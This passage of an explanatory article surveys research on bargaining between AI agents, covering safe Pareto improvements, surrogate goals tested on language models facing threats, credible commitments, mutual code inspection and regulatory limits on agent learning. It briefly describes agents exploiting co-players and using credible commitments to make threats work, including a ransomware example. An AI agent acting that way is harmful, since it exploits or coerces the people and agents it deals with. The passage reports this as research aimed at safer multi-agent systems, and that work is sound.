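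Many games also have no safe Pareto improvement, or only a lopsided one. In the asymmetric concert game, for example, Bach gives Bea 4 and Stan 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Without payments, neither concert can become better for one friend without becoming worse for the other, so both pairs of payoffs have to stay the same. This means a change that keeps each friend's payoffs in proportion can't raise the 0 they each get when they miss each other.

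If the friends can pay each other, an improvement exists, but only for Bea. When the agents settle on Stravinsky, the friends would go to Bach and Bea would pay Stan 1, so she could get 3 instead of 2. When the agents disagree, she could get 2 instead of 0. Stan's payoffs would stay the same, including his 0 after a disagreement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how common such improvements are by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player. The first row of the table is for the 2021 method. Burning money means committing to destroy some of one's own payoff, which sometimes helps to keep the proportions right.

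| What the principals can do | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Only one player can gain | Players prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agents' goals and options | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Use a token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Use a token game and burn money | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Use a token game and pay each other | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments help most, but in 71 per cent of the games where they make an improvement possible, only one player can gain. The principals may also have to bargain over which improvement to adopt, as the last column shows. With payments, this happens in 18 per cent of the games that have an improvement. Changing the agents' goals rarely causes such a dispute, though it is also rarely possible. These are random games, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common these outcomes would be in real negotiations.

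Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose that, before the agents play, the principals sell an outsider a contract that pays out if both agents choose to dare. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, a clash gives the players a total of −18 and every other outcome gives them 6. The principals agree never to clash in reality. If both slips say "dare", they swerve and pay the contract holder 24, which leaves them as badly off as a clash would. A buyer who expects each agent to dare with probability 1/6 would pay up to 2/3 for the contract, and the principals keep this money whatever happens.

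The scheme works like insurance in reverse. It depends on the buyer having no influence over the agents, and on the principals not committing to aggressive strategies beforehand to raise the price. The players also mustn't learn the price before they play, since they could infer from a high price that a clash was likely.

Other researchers have adapted the idea to different settings. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players submit programs that react to each other and "renegotiate" to a better outcome whenever their default choices would clash. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a third party, such as someone who chooses the rules for Alice and Bob. The third party can sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how either game will go, which could help a marketplace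 operator.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, Alice may waste $100 and Bob's business may suffer. Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

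Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares equally about the harmless threat and the original kind. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original kind, but this would change how the agent deals with people who don't know about surrogate goals.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 gave in to each. They compared three main methods:

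- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Another was to train the model further on examples, so that it responded to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- The third split the task into steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote this as the corresponding ordinary threat. In a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals, it then responded to the rewritten version.

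The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in to it.

Further training and the three-step method both matched the models' usual responses closely, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. A model with this surrogate goal shouldn't protect banknotes in situations unrelated to threats. In 1,216 such situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for further training. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5 per cent when the models reasoned first and more than 10 per cent when they didn't.

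By default, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to write more elaborate prompts to get a usable baseline. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could also only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could run its own advertisements in reply to Alice's, it would be unclear what the matching reply to burned money should be. The experiment had no real Alice, so it doesn't show whether a threatening agent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

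### Commitments

All these schemes rely on commitments that people or agents can't easily break. Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible if others believe that whoever made it will keep it. AI systems may be able to make some commitments that people can't. For example, a person can't choose to forget a rival's accounts, but a company could build an agent that erases confidential information, so two companies might let their agents exchange proof of costs.

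Commitments are most useful against the temptation to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a bargaining problem, the players also have to choose what to commit to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that many theorems show commitments can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. Bea and Stan could therefore commit to a coin with any bias towards Bach, but the theorems don't determine which bias to use.

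The ability to commit credibly also makes threats more effective. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, where victims are more likely to pay a hacker who can credibly promise to restore their data. Agents can also make incompatible commitments, as in Schelling's example of the two letters, and in a network of agents a few commitments could set off many others.

Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, but that doesn't guarantee good judgement. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

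They also suggest building agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. This would have saved the sale of Schelling's house. However, making commitments more flexible also weakens them, because a co-player who expects the agent to renegotiate has less reason to rely on its promises. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents able to make commitments were not yet widespread, and recommended studying the risks and benefits early.

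### Agents that can inspect each other

One agent could also read another's code, or run a copy of the other agent many times to see how it behaves. In theory, this reduces losses from mistrust. According to Hammond and colleagues, reading each other's code had not yet found practical uses, and nobody had studied simulation among strategic agents in the real world.

Inspecting a co-player before meeting it would correct the kind of mistaken belief that leads to impasse. The agent that demanded 0.8 because it had trained only with co-players that gave in easily could try its demand on a copy of the real co-player, see the copy refuse, and ask for less. But if only one side can inspect the other, it gains a large advantage, because an agent that learns its co-player would accept 0.2 will offer exactly 0.2.

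If both sides can inspect each other, principals have a reason to deploy stubborn agents, because the other side can see that the stubbornness is real. Bea and Stan's protocol had the same problem, although their agents announced their rules truthfully. Transparency removes errors about what the other agent will accept, but it doesn't stop principals from choosing agents that accept fewer agreements.

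A more modest kind of transparency would let a company prove which model it is running. Hammond and colleagues mention cryptographic methods for proving, without exposing private data, that a particular model produced an answer. A supplier could then tell if a customer had replaced its purchasing agent. Permanent identifiers would also let agents build reputations, including for carrying out threats, though an agent would have to bear the losses from doing so and avoid later punishment.

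### Limits on how agents change

Regulators or market operators could also limit how much agents' learning changes one another's environment. For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest pausing interactions or returning agents to earlier strategies when behaviour goes beyond set limits. For the most important systems, they also suggest limiting the size and frequency of learning updates and the number of agents that interact.

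Pauses have a precedent in finance. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another, and trading was temporarily halted. Later research concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A halt gives people time to step in when agents act much faster than humans can.

Returning to an earlier strategy is harder, because the other agents may have changed their strategies. In the stag hunt, a learner that goes back to hunting stag after its co-player has almost stopped hunting it will do badly unless the co-player goes back too. A rule that reverses updates would therefore have to apply to all the agents involved.

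Smaller updates help in some cases. But in Piliouras and Yu's model of hedge funds, the safe learning speed falls as more capital enters the market, so a regulator would have to keep revising the limit on speed or cap the number of funds. When agents push each other in the same direction, smaller updates only slow the divergence, as they would for the two learners whose predictions went to infinity.

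Limiting how often agents update would give co-players longer to learn how an agent behaves, but the limits may have to be similar for everyone. In the experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper updated once for every five updates by its co-player, and learned to exploit that co-player. If a regulator made only the largest companies' agents update less often, those agents might gain an advantage over smaller companies' agents.

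The timing of updates also matters, and Hammond and colleagues leave open whether agents should update together or at different times. If Bea's and Stan's agents both switch concerts after a mismatch, they miss each other again, but if only one may switch at a time, they meet on the next attempt.

Companies would also need new documentation. A "model card" describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs, for a system that stays the same after release. Hammond and colleagues recommend "reward reports" for systems that keep learning and "ecosystem graphs" for monitoring many systems together. They offer all these measures as proposals, and note that research on such dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems.

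Limits on updates can't help two agents that meet only once, because neither deals with the other long enough for a change to matter. Documentation of the kinds of co-player each agent trained with might help. For example, a supplier could see that a customer's negotiating agent had trained only with counterparts who gave way. In that case, neither company would know how the agent reacts to a refusal.
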